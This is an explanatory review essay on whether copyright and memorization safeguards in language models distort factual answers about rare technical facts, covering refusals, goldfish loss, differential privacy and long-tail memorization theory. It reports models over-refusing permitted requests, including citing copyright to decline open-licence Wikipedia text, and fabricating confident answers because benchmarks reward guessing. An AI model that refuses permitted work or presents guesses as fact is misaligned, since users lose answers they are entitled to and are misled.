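# Do memorization and copyright safeguards distort factual answers in niche technical domains?

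## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, which it learns to do by training on an enormous body of writing. Much of this writing is under copyright, and models sometimes reproduce parts of it word for word. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) starts from the lawsuit that the *New York Times* filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, which included examples of GPT-4 continuing *Times* articles for hundreds of words with only a few changed. Copyright safeguards are the measures developers take against such copying, from changes in training to filters on the finished answer. If a safeguard steers a model away from the wording of its sources, it may also steer the model away from their content, especially in technical fields where only a few documents state a given fact.

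Suppose an engineer asks a chatbot, with web search off, how much moisture a board may contain when it is glued, according to a little-read, copyrighted standard for laminated timber. The relevant clause of this fictional standard reads: "The moisture content of any single board shall not exceed 11.5% at the time of gluing." The chatbot's answer can go wrong in three ways, and each could be caused by the safeguards or by something else.

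The chatbot may reply that limits vary and that the engineer should consult the standard. This is hedging, which means giving a vague, qualified or refused answer where a definite one was possible. A model with no trace of the clause in its weights (the learned numbers that store what it keeps from training) would be right to reply this way, but a model that has the figure and has learned to decline requests for text from standards would give much the same reply. The second case is realistic. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge their own certainty, most refusals came on questions that required an exact word from a text, and most of those refusals concerned copyright. They came mainly from OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini 2.5 family. Anthropic's models and Gemini 3 almost never refused, and reported lower confidence instead.

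Or the chatbot may answer that the average moisture content of the boards should stay below 11.5%. This keeps the correct number but changes the rule, because an average below 11.5% can include a board above that limit, and in standards "should" usually marks a recommendation, while "shall" marks a requirement. A rewording that changes the technical meaning of the source is a paraphrase error. It could result from training that rewards a model for rewording, or from a trade article that summarized the clause loosely and was the only version in the model's training data.

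The last possibility is "12%", which is a fabrication, meaning a definite but false answer that the model presents as fact. Ignorance easily explains it. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) separates errors about facts that training never effectively covered from errors about facts that the model met but stored too imprecisely. A model that stored 11.5 imprecisely could well give the rounder figure from a neighbouring standard instead. (The weights may also hold the figure without the question bringing it out, a kind of failure that *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) calls the bottleneck.) But a filter that blocks "11.5" after those particular words could produce the same answer, because the model would pick the next most likely number. Deleting the figure from the weights can also cause fabrication. *REDaCT* (2026) reports tests of three earlier deletion methods, using questions about authors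 whose details the model was supposed to forget. On two of the three test sets, more than 92% of the answers that leaked nothing contained made-up details. With the method that *REDaCT* proposes, the model refused every time, so fabrication seems to depend on the deletion method.

### Memorized text and known facts

Cooper and Grimmelmann count a piece of training data as memorized when someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. They call it regurgitation when the model outputs such a copy, whatever the user intended. They also insist that much of what a model learns is not memorization. Verbatim memorization, the ability to reproduce a passage word for word or nearly so, therefore differs from factual recall, which is answering a question correctly from the weights alone.

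Length matters to the first and hardly at all to the second. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the field's minimum evidence of memorization as a match of 50 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, or roughly 37 English words. Anything much shorter may be a common phrase or an echo of the prompt. The timber clause has 16 words, so by that standard a chatbot's perfect recital of it would not be evidence of memorization, and a safeguard that reacted only to 50-token matches would let it through. A safeguard with a much lower threshold would block the clause, but it would also block many sentences that were not copied.

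Experiments have separated the two abilities. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained repeatedly on one sentence stating a fact could recall it and recognize paraphrases, but they did much worse on questions that required them to apply the fact or combine it with another. More repetition did not consistently help, but training on varied restatements and questions closed most of the gap. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) likewise found that memorizing source sentences transferred less well to factual questions than training on paraphrases did, although this advantage reversed with large enough training batches.

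So a model that can recite the timber clause may still be unable to tell the engineer whether a 12% board is acceptable. Suppressing the wording could still impair the model's knowledge of the fact, however. A long-tail fact, one stated in very few training documents, tends to lack the varied restatements that help a model answer questions about it. Models can also pick up exact wording after little repetition. In *Hubble* (2025), models trained on data with planted passages began to prefer a planted sentence to its paraphrase after as few as four copies, though this is much easier than reciting the sentence.

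### Facts, expression and exact wording

Copyright law draws a similar line, for reasons of its own. The leading American authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). Feist had taken listings from Rural's telephone directory for a larger one. In the finished book 1,309 entries matched Rural's exactly, among them four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to catch copyists. Feist won all the same. Copyright protects original expression, and nobody originates a fact; a person who finds one has only discovered it. Others may take the facts from a publication, the Court wrote, "but not the precise words used to present them." Copyright in a compilation of facts is accordingly thin: it covers whatever original wording the compiler adds and an original selection or arrangement, and leaves the data free. (European Union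 law adds a separate right in databases that took substantial investment, so bulk copying of bare values can infringe there.)

On this view the chatbot may give the engineer the figure of 11.5%. The rest of the clause is harder to handle, because "any single board" and "shall" are part of both the wording and the rule. An exact-wording fact is one that is correct only in the source's own words or figures, such as a limit value, a formula or a clause of a standard. A safeguard that steers a model away from the source's wording can also keep it from stating such a fact correctly.

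Courts have met the same difficulty with real standards. ASTM, a non-profit that writes and sells technical standards, sued UpCodes, a company that posts standards which building codes have made part of the law. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc.* (2026), the appeals court refused to order the texts taken down while the case continues. It thought UpCodes's fair use defence would probably succeed, partly because technical standards are factual works and partly because nobody can publish the law without copying it. The ruling is preliminary and relies heavily on the standards' legal force, so it gives less support for copying a standard that no law has adopted, like the one for timber.

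Copyright safeguards do not closely follow copyright law. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that technical proof of memorization differs from legal proof of copying, and a model's refusals can fail to match either. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) records GPT models citing copyright policy when they refused to repeat Wikipedia text, which anyone may reuse under an open licence.

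### Where safeguards act

Developers can intervene at seven points, here in the order in which a model passes through them.

- They can keep protected text out of the training data, and *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) found that obeying websites' requests not to be crawled cost the fairly small models it tested little in performance.
- They can alter the training objective, the score that training tries to improve, for instance with the "goldfish loss", which skips some tokens of each passage and which *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) compares with other remedies.
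- In later training they can reward rewording, as in ParaPO, a method described by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, which teaches a model to prefer a summary to the passage it has memorized, with the loss of legitimate quotations as an obvious hazard.
- Unlearning trains or edits a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain text, and *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) compares two such edits on the open OLMo-2 models.
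- The system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer places ahead of every conversation, can forbid long quotations.
- A decoding filter works while the model is writing and rejects any token that would complete a run of words on a blocklist, a stored collection of texts that the output must not match.
- An output filter compares the finished answer with a blocklist before the user receives it.

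A prompt or a filter doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer can switch it off and ask the timber question again. The earlier measures are harder to undo, and the first of them also makes it harder to distinguish a safeguard's effect from ignorance. If a developer left the timber standard out of the training data for fear of a lawsuit, the safeguard caused the model's ignorance.

### The difference between drops

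A wrong answer about the timber standard therefore says little about its cause. What can help is a comparison over many questions, some about protected documents and some about unprotected documents that are equally obscure and equally technical, with the safeguard off and then on. The difference between drops is the accuracy lost on the protected material minus the accuracy lost on the unprotected material. With invented figures:

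- Protected standards: 60% correct with the safeguard off, 45% with it on, a drop of 15 points.
- Comparable unprotected documents: 62% off, 58% on, a drop of 4 points.

The difference is 11 points. The model gets facts it never learned wrong under both settings, so they add nothing to either drop. General damage to the model affects both kinds of document, so it cancels out if the two sets are comparable.

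Because of that cancelling, a safeguard that harmed all factual answers equally would score zero. General harm is a real possibility. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that unlearning by training on false replacement facts substantially raised the rate of hallucination, the field's usual word for false output, on unrelated tasks. Both drops therefore need reporting, as well as the difference between them.

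### How far researchers have tested it

In July 2025, Xiong and colleagues described whether reducing memorization affects hallucination as an open problem in memorization research, and wrote that they had seen no analysis of it. They mainly hoped that less memorization might lead to fewer hallucinations about the memorized subjects. The worry about technical answers is that it might lead to more.

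No study published by December 2026 appears to answer the question directly, which would require testing rare technical facts with a copyright safeguard switched on and off, and comparing protected with unprotected sources. The closest study concerns privacy. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested differential privacy, a training method that caps the influence of any single piece of text and adds random noise. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 231 on science topics that were newer than its original training data, and had it write each article from the title alone. On average, 56.1% of the claims in its science articles were correct with ordinary training, compared with about 53.5% with differential privacy.

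The gap was wider when privacy applied from the start of training. VaultGemma, a small model trained this way, scored 39.5% on the science articles, against 50.4% for its closest ordinary counterpart. However, none of the ordinary models matched it in both size and training data. In another experiment, GPT-2, an older and smaller model, learned an invented fact that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data, but under the strictest privacy settings it failed to learn facts that appeared 60 times per pass.

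This is good evidence that one way of limiting memorization makes models state more falsehoods, and that repetition protects a fact only up to a point. It does not apply directly to copyright, because most copyright safeguards target particular works. Differential privacy applies equally to every text, which leaves no unrestricted texts for comparison.

Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested copyright safeguards in *CopyShield*, but on much easier material than niche technical questions. They trained Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B on five famous novels to induce memorization, applied three defences in turn, and asked 200 short factual questions such as "Who is Jonathan Harker?". One defence, which trained the model to prefer refusing over copying, almost ended verbatim output, but 58% of the model's factual answers fell into repetitive loops, up from 8%. The same training on Mistral-7B produced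 loops in only 10% of answers, no more than before. Another defence, a detector that uses the model's internal state to refuse requests before any text appears, wrongly refused 16% of the factual questions.

Refusals and garbled rewording are distortions that the engineer might encounter. But answer quality was so low throughout (1.38 on a scale from 1 to 5 for the undefended LLaMA model) that the scores could hardly show a loss of accuracy. All the test questions concerned the protected novels, so the results can't be used to calculate a difference between drops. Dracula is also very different from a little-read timber standard.

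## Why rare facts might depend on memorization: the theory

Theory supports two opposite predictions about how copyright safeguards affect rare facts. The long-tail prediction is that safeguards reduce a model's knowledge of rare facts most. If only one document states a fact, a model must retain something from that document to learn it, so a safeguard that limits what the model retains from single documents makes it lose rare facts but not common ones. The duplication prediction is that safeguards hardly affect niche facts, because models mostly copy text that appears many times in their training data, and a little-read timber standard does not.

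Both predictions could be partly right, since they concern different things a model can retain. The long-tail prediction is about the content of the clause, the 11.5% figure, while the duplication prediction is about the sentence around it.

### Why a model should keep what it has seen once

The long-tail argument comes from *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019). Feldman wanted to explain why the best classifiers, programs that assign a label to an image or a text, fit nearly every label in their training data, including those of odd examples that look useless. In such data a few kinds of example are common and many are rare, so many kinds appear exactly once in a training set. One appearance doesn't show whether an example belongs to a kind that will turn up again or is just an outlier, so a learning algorithm does best by memorizing all of these examples.

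A small example, with frequencies in proportions that Feldman uses, illustrates how much accuracy a model might lose by not memorizing. Suppose engineers ask about 500 facts that each account for one question in 1,000, and 500,000 others that each account for one in a million. Each group then makes up half of all questions. A model trains on 1,000 documents that each state one fact, with the same frequencies as the questions, and it cannot infer any fact from the others. On average, 184 of the more frequent facts and about 500 of the very rare ones will appear exactly once in the training documents.

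A model that memorizes every fact in its training data can answer 31.7% of future questions, while one that memorizes only the facts that appear at least twice can answer 13.2%. Nearly all of this 18.5-point difference comes from the 184 facts, and memorizing the other 500 adds only 0.05 points. But the model has no way to keep only the 184, because all of these facts look alike in the training data.

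Feldman's theorem puts this in general form:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (number of singletons the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average frequency, among future questions, of an item that appeared once in training. In the small case a singleton has a 27% chance of being one of the more frequent facts, so τ₁ is about 0.00027, and forgetting 684 singletons again raises the error by 18.5 points. Feldman also works out a more realistic case, with 50,000 examples of 50,000 kinds in a Zipf distribution, where the tenth most common kind is a tenth as frequent as the most common one. About 17% of the examples are then singletons. A ten-way classifier that fails to fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable error of about 15%. This increase nearly vanishes if no kinds have a frequency near one per training set. The argument therefore gives a reason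 to remember a rare fact or clause only if someone will ask about it again.

Limiting memorization adds more error in thinly documented fields. Feldman considers a rule that training on an example may raise the model's chance of predicting that example's label by at most 50 percentage points. With 50,000 examples spread over 5,000 kinds, the rule adds about 1.5 percentage points of error. With 10,000 examples over the same 5,000 kinds, it adds about 3.5. A technical niche resembles the second case because it has many distinct facts and few documents for each.

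What Feldman means by memorization is narrower than it sounds, however. An example's memorization score is the chance that the model gets its label right after training on it, minus the chance after training on everything else. If a model gives the timber limit correctly 90% of the time with the standard in its training data and 5% of the time without it, the score is 0.85. The score depends only on the figure, and a model that had lost the rest of the sentence could still reach it. So a safeguard that stops a model from reciting the clause, and leaves the figure alone, costs nothing on this theory. The gap is narrower for exact-wording facts such as this clause. (Feldman also cites later work showing that, for some kinds of data, a near-optimal learner must retain information about whole examples.)

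Most of the evidence for the theory concerns classifiers. Feldman describes a follow-up in which removing the memorized images from a training set significantly lowered accuracy on new images. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first check of the theory on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of them. If so, forgetting them would do more harm. But a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how far results showing that memorization is necessary extend to more typical datasets.

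### The ceiling under differential privacy

Differential privacy, the training method that caps the influence of any single piece of text, lets the long-tail prediction be stated precisely. If two training runs use data that differ by one document, the probability of any outcome after one run can be at most e^ε times its probability after the other, plus δ. A smaller ε makes the method stricter, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

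Let the outcome be that the model answers "11.5%". Write p₀ for its probability when no training document states the limit, and p₁ for its probability when one document does. The definition then gives

p₁ ≤ e^ε × p₀ + δ

With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. If a model trained without the fact would guess it once in 1,000 tries, training on one document that contains it can raise the chance of a correct answer to at most about 0.7%. Each further document multiplies that limit by 7.4 again, to about 5.5% with two documents and 40% with three. With four, the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit. (The δ terms also accumulate, but with δ at one in a million they add less than 0.01% after three documents.) The formula therefore limits learning of a fact that appears in one or two documents, but not one that appears in hundreds.

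The chance of guessing correctly matters as much as ε. A model that has seen many timber standards may know that such limits cluster around 12%, and might guess 11.5% one time in 20. One document could then raise its accuracy to 37%. The model has no similar basis for guessing an arbitrary part number. Because a model might also favour the right figure by luck, Feldman proves the limit on accuracy for the average over all the answers that could have been correct.

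These are ceilings, and real training can stay far below them, as GPT-2's did in the experiment by Ramesh and colleagues.

None of the copyright safeguards in use comes with a guarantee of this kind, but leaving a document out of the training data has the same effect as setting both ε and δ to zero for that document. Then p₁ equals p₀, and the model learns nothing from the document. The restriction applies only to the chosen document, so the model can still learn the figure from an unprotected trade article that repeats it. The theory applies less closely to edits to a finished model's weights, but one such edit, meant to remove memorized text, also reduced the model's performance more on rare relations than on common ones.

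### Copying grows with duplication

The duplication prediction rests on experiments about what models reproduce. Xiong and colleagues survey two from 2022. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of copies of a text in the training data more than doubles how often models reproduce it, and that models seldom memorize text with few copies. Lee and colleagues found that models generated ten times as much memorized text when developers left duplicates in the training data. The models in both experiments were small by current standards. Larger models memorize more, and work from 2024 suggests that a model can memorize even rare passages late in training.

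Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) studied how memorization varies between individual works in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download, all from 2024 or earlier. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection on which Meta trained its Llama models. The researchers picked half at random and half by hand, including both popular and obscure titles.

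For each stretch of 100 tokens, the researchers gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the 50 individual token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly. If the model gives every correct token a 90% chance, the full continuation has only a 0.5% chance. They counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They repeated this every ten characters through the book. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one extractable continuation. When they ran the same test on books published after the Llama models were trained, it found only copyright notices and popular quotations, so chance matches are not a serious problem.

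Llama 3.1 70B memorized the most. It retained about 0.6% of the passages in Books3 on average, but coverage varied widely between books. Of the 200 books, 126 had coverage below 2% and 41 had at least 10%, including 15 with more than 50%.

| Book | Coverage in Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96.3% |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 88.8% |
| *Beloved* | 12.5% |
| *The DevOps Adoption Playbook* | 1.75% |
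| *The Complete Joy of Homebrewing* | 0.25% |
| *Building and Operating a Realistic Model Railway* | 0.14% |
| *The Art of Bonsai* | 0.00% |

The practical and technical titles are close to zero, which matches the duplication prediction. None of the 200 books is a technical standard, but the result for a little-read standard should be closer to that for the model railway manual than to that for *Harry Potter*.

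The figures are lower bounds, and longer prompts can extract more memorized text. With 800 tokens of context instead of 50, coverage of *Beloved* rose to nearly 80%, although coverage of other books hardly changed. Memorization also varies within a book. Cooper and colleagues found that models from Meta, Alibaba and Google had memorized the same famous passages of *Beloved*, which many websites quote. A model could likewise memorize a clause that building regulations, textbooks and trade sites all repeat, even if it has memorized nothing else in the standard.

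The test also detects only exact wording, so near-zero coverage of technical books doesn't refute Feldman's theory. But the low coverage suggests that safeguards which act on copied passages will rarely have any from these books to act on.

### Fabrication without a safeguard

Another theory explains fabrication without involving safeguards. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) considers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be inferred from patterns in the data. Pretraining, the first stage of training, tends to make a model calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it assigns match how often things occur in its data. A calibrated model must leave some probability for facts that were not in that data. The data don't show which version of such a fact is true, and every birthday has 364 wrong dates, so most of that probability goes to false statements.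 Alan Turing found that the probability of unseen facts is roughly the share of observations that occurred only once.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". The error rate is at least the singleton rate, apart from corrections that are small for a large, well-calibrated model. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

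The small case with 1,000 documents follows the same pattern. In it, 684 documents stated a fact that no other document stated, a singleton rate of 68%, and the model with a perfect memory still failed on 68% of the questions. All its failures were on facts missing from its training data. The singleton rate indicates how much the training data leave out, and a model could reach the minimum error while answering every singleton correctly. The two theories are therefore compatible. Even without a safeguard, the failure rate could not fall below 68%, and a safeguard that made the model forget its singletons would raise it to 87%.

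Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason why pretraining should lead to fabrication about facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data. Wrong answers about a well-documented fact therefore need another explanation, which might be a weak model, errors in the data or a safeguard.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it fails to do so because of how developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under this grading, a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average and an admission of ignorance earns none, so guessing always gives a higher expected score. When they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.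 They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses nine points, for example, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

This account explains the engineer's "12%" very well. It is a much weaker explanation for the reply that limits vary and the engineer should consult the standard. A model trained to do well on such tests should guess more often than it hedges. Unexpected hedging is therefore better evidence of a safeguard than fabrication, though developers can also train models to decline when unsure.

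### What the theories imply for the timber standard

Suppose one training document contains the moisture clause. If the long-tail prediction holds, a safeguard that limits what the model retains from that document should make it hedge, or give the figure from a neighbouring standard, on some questions it would otherwise answer correctly. The difference between drops should be positive, and largest for facts that appear in the fewest documents.

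If the duplication prediction holds, the model never stored the sentence, so there is no copied text for a filter to block or for training that rewards summary over recitation to discourage. The difference between drops should be near zero for the timber standard and should grow with the number of copies, so it should be largest for *Dracula* and the most quoted clauses of famous standards. Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts that the model will answer "12%" about equally often with the safeguard on and off.

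An experiment could therefore vary the number of training documents that state a fact and measure how the loss of accuracy changes. The loss might well be high for both the rarest facts, because of training restrictions, and the most copied ones, because of filters. Neither prediction covers a model that has learned to refuse any request that mentions a standard, since its refusals depend on the question and not on the number of copies in its training data.

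Real models break several of the assumptions, which mostly reduces the harm that Feldman's argument predicts. Technical facts are seldom arbitrary. A moisture limit, for example, has to suit the glue and the wood, so a model can often get close without having seen the standard, although a close answer is still wrong for an exact-wording fact. The argument also requires that learning from one example carries over to related questions, and the more general version of Feldman's theorem scales the harm from forgetting by the strength of this carry-over. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* found that the carry-over can be weak in language models. If a model could never have used the clause to answer the engineer, losing the clause does not make its answer worse. Feldman also compares learners with the best possible one, whereas actual models forget many things they have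 seen once, even without safeguards.

Kalai and colleagues' theory of fabrication assumes that the training data has no errors and that each fact is written in only one way. They expect more errors where these conditions fail, as they do when trade articles loosely restate a technical limit. But the theory's minimum error rate applies only to calibrated models. A deployed chatbot need not be calibrated, and it can avoid the errors altogether by declining to answer.

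The duplication prediction is weakest in its count of copies. A standard with few readers may still have many partial copies, because regulations, course notes and product sheets repeat its key limits, often in the original words. Engineers are most likely to ask about the clauses that set these limits, and a model is more likely to have memorized those clauses than the standard's low readership would suggest.

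## Experiments that limit copying during pretraining

A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, so limiting copying at this stage could prevent it from learning a rare fact at all. Researchers have tested two limits on large training runs. The goldfish loss leaves selected tokens out of training, while differential privacy limits the influence of each piece of text and adds noise. Both nearly eliminate verbatim copying. With the goldfish loss, whether a model learns a rare fact depends on how many different wordings of it the training data contain, whereas with differential privacy it depends on how many pieces of text state the fact, even in identical words.

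### How the goldfish loss hides tokens

In ordinary pretraining, a model reads a passage and, at each position, gives a probability to the token that really comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, left some tokens out of the average:

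loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ × log P(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Gᵢ is 0 for a hidden token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens that count toward the loss. The model still receives a hidden token as context for later tokens, but isn't trained to predict it. If the model later starts to recite the passage, it has to guess at that position, and a wrong guess usually makes the output diverge from the original.

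Hans and colleagues use a hash function to choose which tokens the loss skips. The function turns the h tokens before a position into a number between 0 and 1, and if the number is below 1/k, the loss skips the token at that position. With k = 4, it skips about a quarter of all tokens. The number looks random, but the same h tokens always give the same number, so the loss skips the same tokens each time a wording recurs. If the tokens were chosen at random, the loss would skip different ones in each copy, and the model would eventually train on all of them.

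The choice of h can affect whether a model learns a fact. Hans and colleagues warn that with h = 7, a model might never learn to end "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power" with "Power", because the same seven tokens come before that word wherever the full name appears. They chose h = 13 because runs of 13 tokens seldom recur except in copied text.

They also use a small calculation to show why the method breaks up long copies. Suppose a model predicts each trained token with 99.9% probability and guesses each hidden one with 95%. At k = 3, its chance of reciting 256 tokens correctly falls from 77% to 1%, but its chance of reciting 16 tokens falls only from 98% to 75%, so it can usually still recite a short clause. However, 95% is plausible for ordinary words, which are easy to guess from grammar and context. A moisture limit or a part number is much harder to guess, so a model could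 restore nearly all the words of a technical clause and still get the figure wrong.

### What hidden tokens cost a rare fact

Suppose only the timber standard states the 11.5% limit, always in the same words, and the figure is a single token. The hash then has a 1/k chance of hiding it, which is 25% at k = 4 and 2% at k = 50, the setting used in later and larger experiments. If the figure is hidden in one copy of the standard, it is hidden in all of them, so more copies don't help.

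Many tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, split numbers into single characters, so 11.5 becomes four tokens. The chance that the hash hides at least one of them is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 68%, at k = 4, and about 8% at k = 50. Hiding one token can be enough to make the model get the number wrong. If the hash hides the second "1", the model has to predict it from other standards in its training data, and may well write "12%". If the hash hides the decimal point, the model may stop at "11%". The model will sometimes predict the hidden token correctly, so 68% and 8% are upper limits on the share of such facts that the goldfish loss removes.

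The risk falls quickly when the figure also appears in other wordings, because the tokens before it differ and the hash gives a new number. The model misses a token completely only if the hash hides it in every wording.

| Different wordings | One token, k = 4 | Four tokens, k = 4 | One token, k = 50 | Four tokens, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 68% | 2% | 8% |
| 2 | 6% | 23% | 0.04% | 0.2% |
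| 3 | 1.6% | 6% | 0.0008% | 0.003% |

A "different wording" can be a very small change. In the timber clause, the figure comes after about ten tokens, so with h = 13 the hash also includes the end of the previous sentence. A textbook that quotes the clause exactly but after a different sentence therefore counts as a second wording. The facts at risk are those with a single source that nobody quotes or restates.

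If developers apply the goldfish loss to all their training data, it hides figures in protected and unprotected documents alike, so comparing the drops in accuracy between the two groups would not reveal the harm. Hans and colleagues suggest applying the method only to high-risk sources, in which case the comparison could reveal it.

### Comparisons with matched models

Hans and colleagues pretrained models of 1.1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. One model used the ordinary loss, several used the goldfish loss, and a control model never saw the passages. At k = 4, 81% of the goldfish model's attempts to recite a passage first went wrong at a hidden token, so even 50 repetitions had generally not taught it those tokens. At k = 3 and k = 4, the goldfish models' output overlapped with the passages about as little as the control's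 did. In a harsher test, the researchers trained Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on 100 Wikipedia articles 100 times. It could recite 84 of them after ordinary training and none after goldfish training with k = 4.

The goldfish model reproduced the content of the passages better than their wording. On BERTScore, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning, its continuations scored 75%, compared with 97% after ordinary training and 5% for the control. This suggests that the model learned what the passages were about. But two sentences that differ only in giving 11.5% or 12% would score almost the same, so the result is little evidence of whether the model learned facts that depend on exact wording.

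The ordinary, goldfish and control models performed similarly on most of the standard benchmarks. Because the control did about as well without seeing the 2,000 passages as the ordinary model did after seeing them 50 times, these benchmarks would hardly detect the loss of a few facts from the passages. The control did clearly worse only on BoolQ, where the goldfish models improved as much as the ordinary one. But BoolQ supplies a passage with each yes-or-no question, so it tests reading more than factual recall.

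Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) ran a larger matched comparison in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*. They pretrained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, once with the ordinary loss and once with the goldfish loss at k = 50 and h = 50. About 2% of the data came from out-of-copyright books on Project Gutenberg, which stood in for protected works, and the models saw selected excerpts between 1 and 128 times. The researchers measured copying with Rouge-L, the share of the original that reappears in the same order, with gaps allowed. Unrelated texts score about 0.18.

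After 128 exposures, the ordinary 8B model scored above 0.95 on most excerpts, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4. The goldfish scores were still above the level of unrelated text, and they rose with model size and repetition. Larger ordinary models also needed fewer exposures for substantial recitation, about 64 at 1B, 32 at 3B and 16 at 8B. Xu and colleagues extrapolate that a 70B model might need only two or three. If so, the duplication prediction, that models hardly ever copy niche documents, becomes weaker as models grow.

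The goldfish models did about as well as the ordinary ones on general benchmarks:

| Test | Score from guessing | 3B ordinary | 3B goldfish | 8B ordinary | 8B goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | about 25% | 73.7% | 71.8% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | about 25% | 38.4% | 36.5% | 42.2% | 43.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 21.9% | 20.7% | 20.6% | 20.4% |
| MMLU | 25% | 25.7% | 25.4% | 24.5% | 27.0% |

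MMLU, which covers school, university and professional subjects, comes closest to testing technical knowledge, but every model scored near chance, so the results can't show whether the goldfish loss removed anything. The models could answer some of the school science questions in the two ARC tests, and those results rule out a large loss of common knowledge in the 8B goldfish model. The 3B goldfish model scored about two points lower on both tests, though gaps of that size could be noise. None of these benchmarks is designed to test facts found in only one or two documents.

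Xu and colleagues also tried a safeguard that keeps protected text away from the start of the context window, the stretch of text that a model processes at once. Models recite most easily from the start of the window, so the researchers replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each repeated excerpt with random text from other books. After 128 exposures, the 8B model's continuations of the remaining text scored 0.18 on Rouge-L, no better than unrelated text. Yet its perplexity on the true continuation, roughly the number of tokens it was choosing among at each step, had fallen from 82 to 3.6. The weights had clearly stored much of the text, although the model did not recite it. Xu and colleagues did not test the model with questions about the excerpts, so it is unknown how much of their content it could have used in an answer.

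### Apertus: the goldfish loss at 70 billion parameters

The largest models trained with the goldfish loss in these experiments are the two Apertus models, which a group led by the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich released in 2025. They have 8 and 70 billion parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens with k = 50 and h = 50. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, tested them on planted Gutenberg excerpts like those of Xu and colleagues. The 70B model's continuations scored 0.178 on Rouge-L for excerpts that were not in its training data and 0.188 for those that appeared there 128 times. When the model always chose the most likely token, its output often became repetitive, which can make copying look rarer than it is. But the scores were just as low when the researchers sampled tokens at random, which removed most of the repetition.

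The exceptions were 22 of 10,672 excerpts that scored at least 0.7, all from works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. Copies of these works elsewhere in the training data had different line breaks or spacing. With h = 50, one extra line-break token changes the hash for the next 50 positions, so tokens hidden in one copy were visible in another. A technical clause would benefit in the same way if many websites reproduced it with small differences in layout, but a little-read standard that exists as a single file would not.

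The knowledge scores are harder to interpret because the group did not train a matching Apertus model without the goldfish loss. In a preliminary 3B experiment, they added the goldfish loss along with a new optimizer and several other changes, and the combination needed 30–40% fewer tokens than their baseline to reach the same loss. This shows only that the goldfish loss did not cancel the gains from the other changes.

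On MMLU, Apertus-8B scored 61.6%, close to the similarly open OLMo2-7B (60.5%) and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (63.4%). Apertus-70B scored 65.2%, well below Llama 3.1 70B (75.9%). The goldfish loss might explain part of that gap, but so might the training data, which excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling and was about 40% non-English. The Apertus group also suspects that it set the 70B model's learning rate too low.

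Hernández-Cano and colleagues also wrote SwitzerlandQA, a test of Swiss regional knowledge that comes closer to measuring knowledge of niche facts. Apertus-8B scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B (62.1% to 58.5%), but the 70B Apertus scored lower than the 70B Llama (60.2% to 68.6%). The models differ in too many ways for either result to be evidence for or against the goldfish loss.

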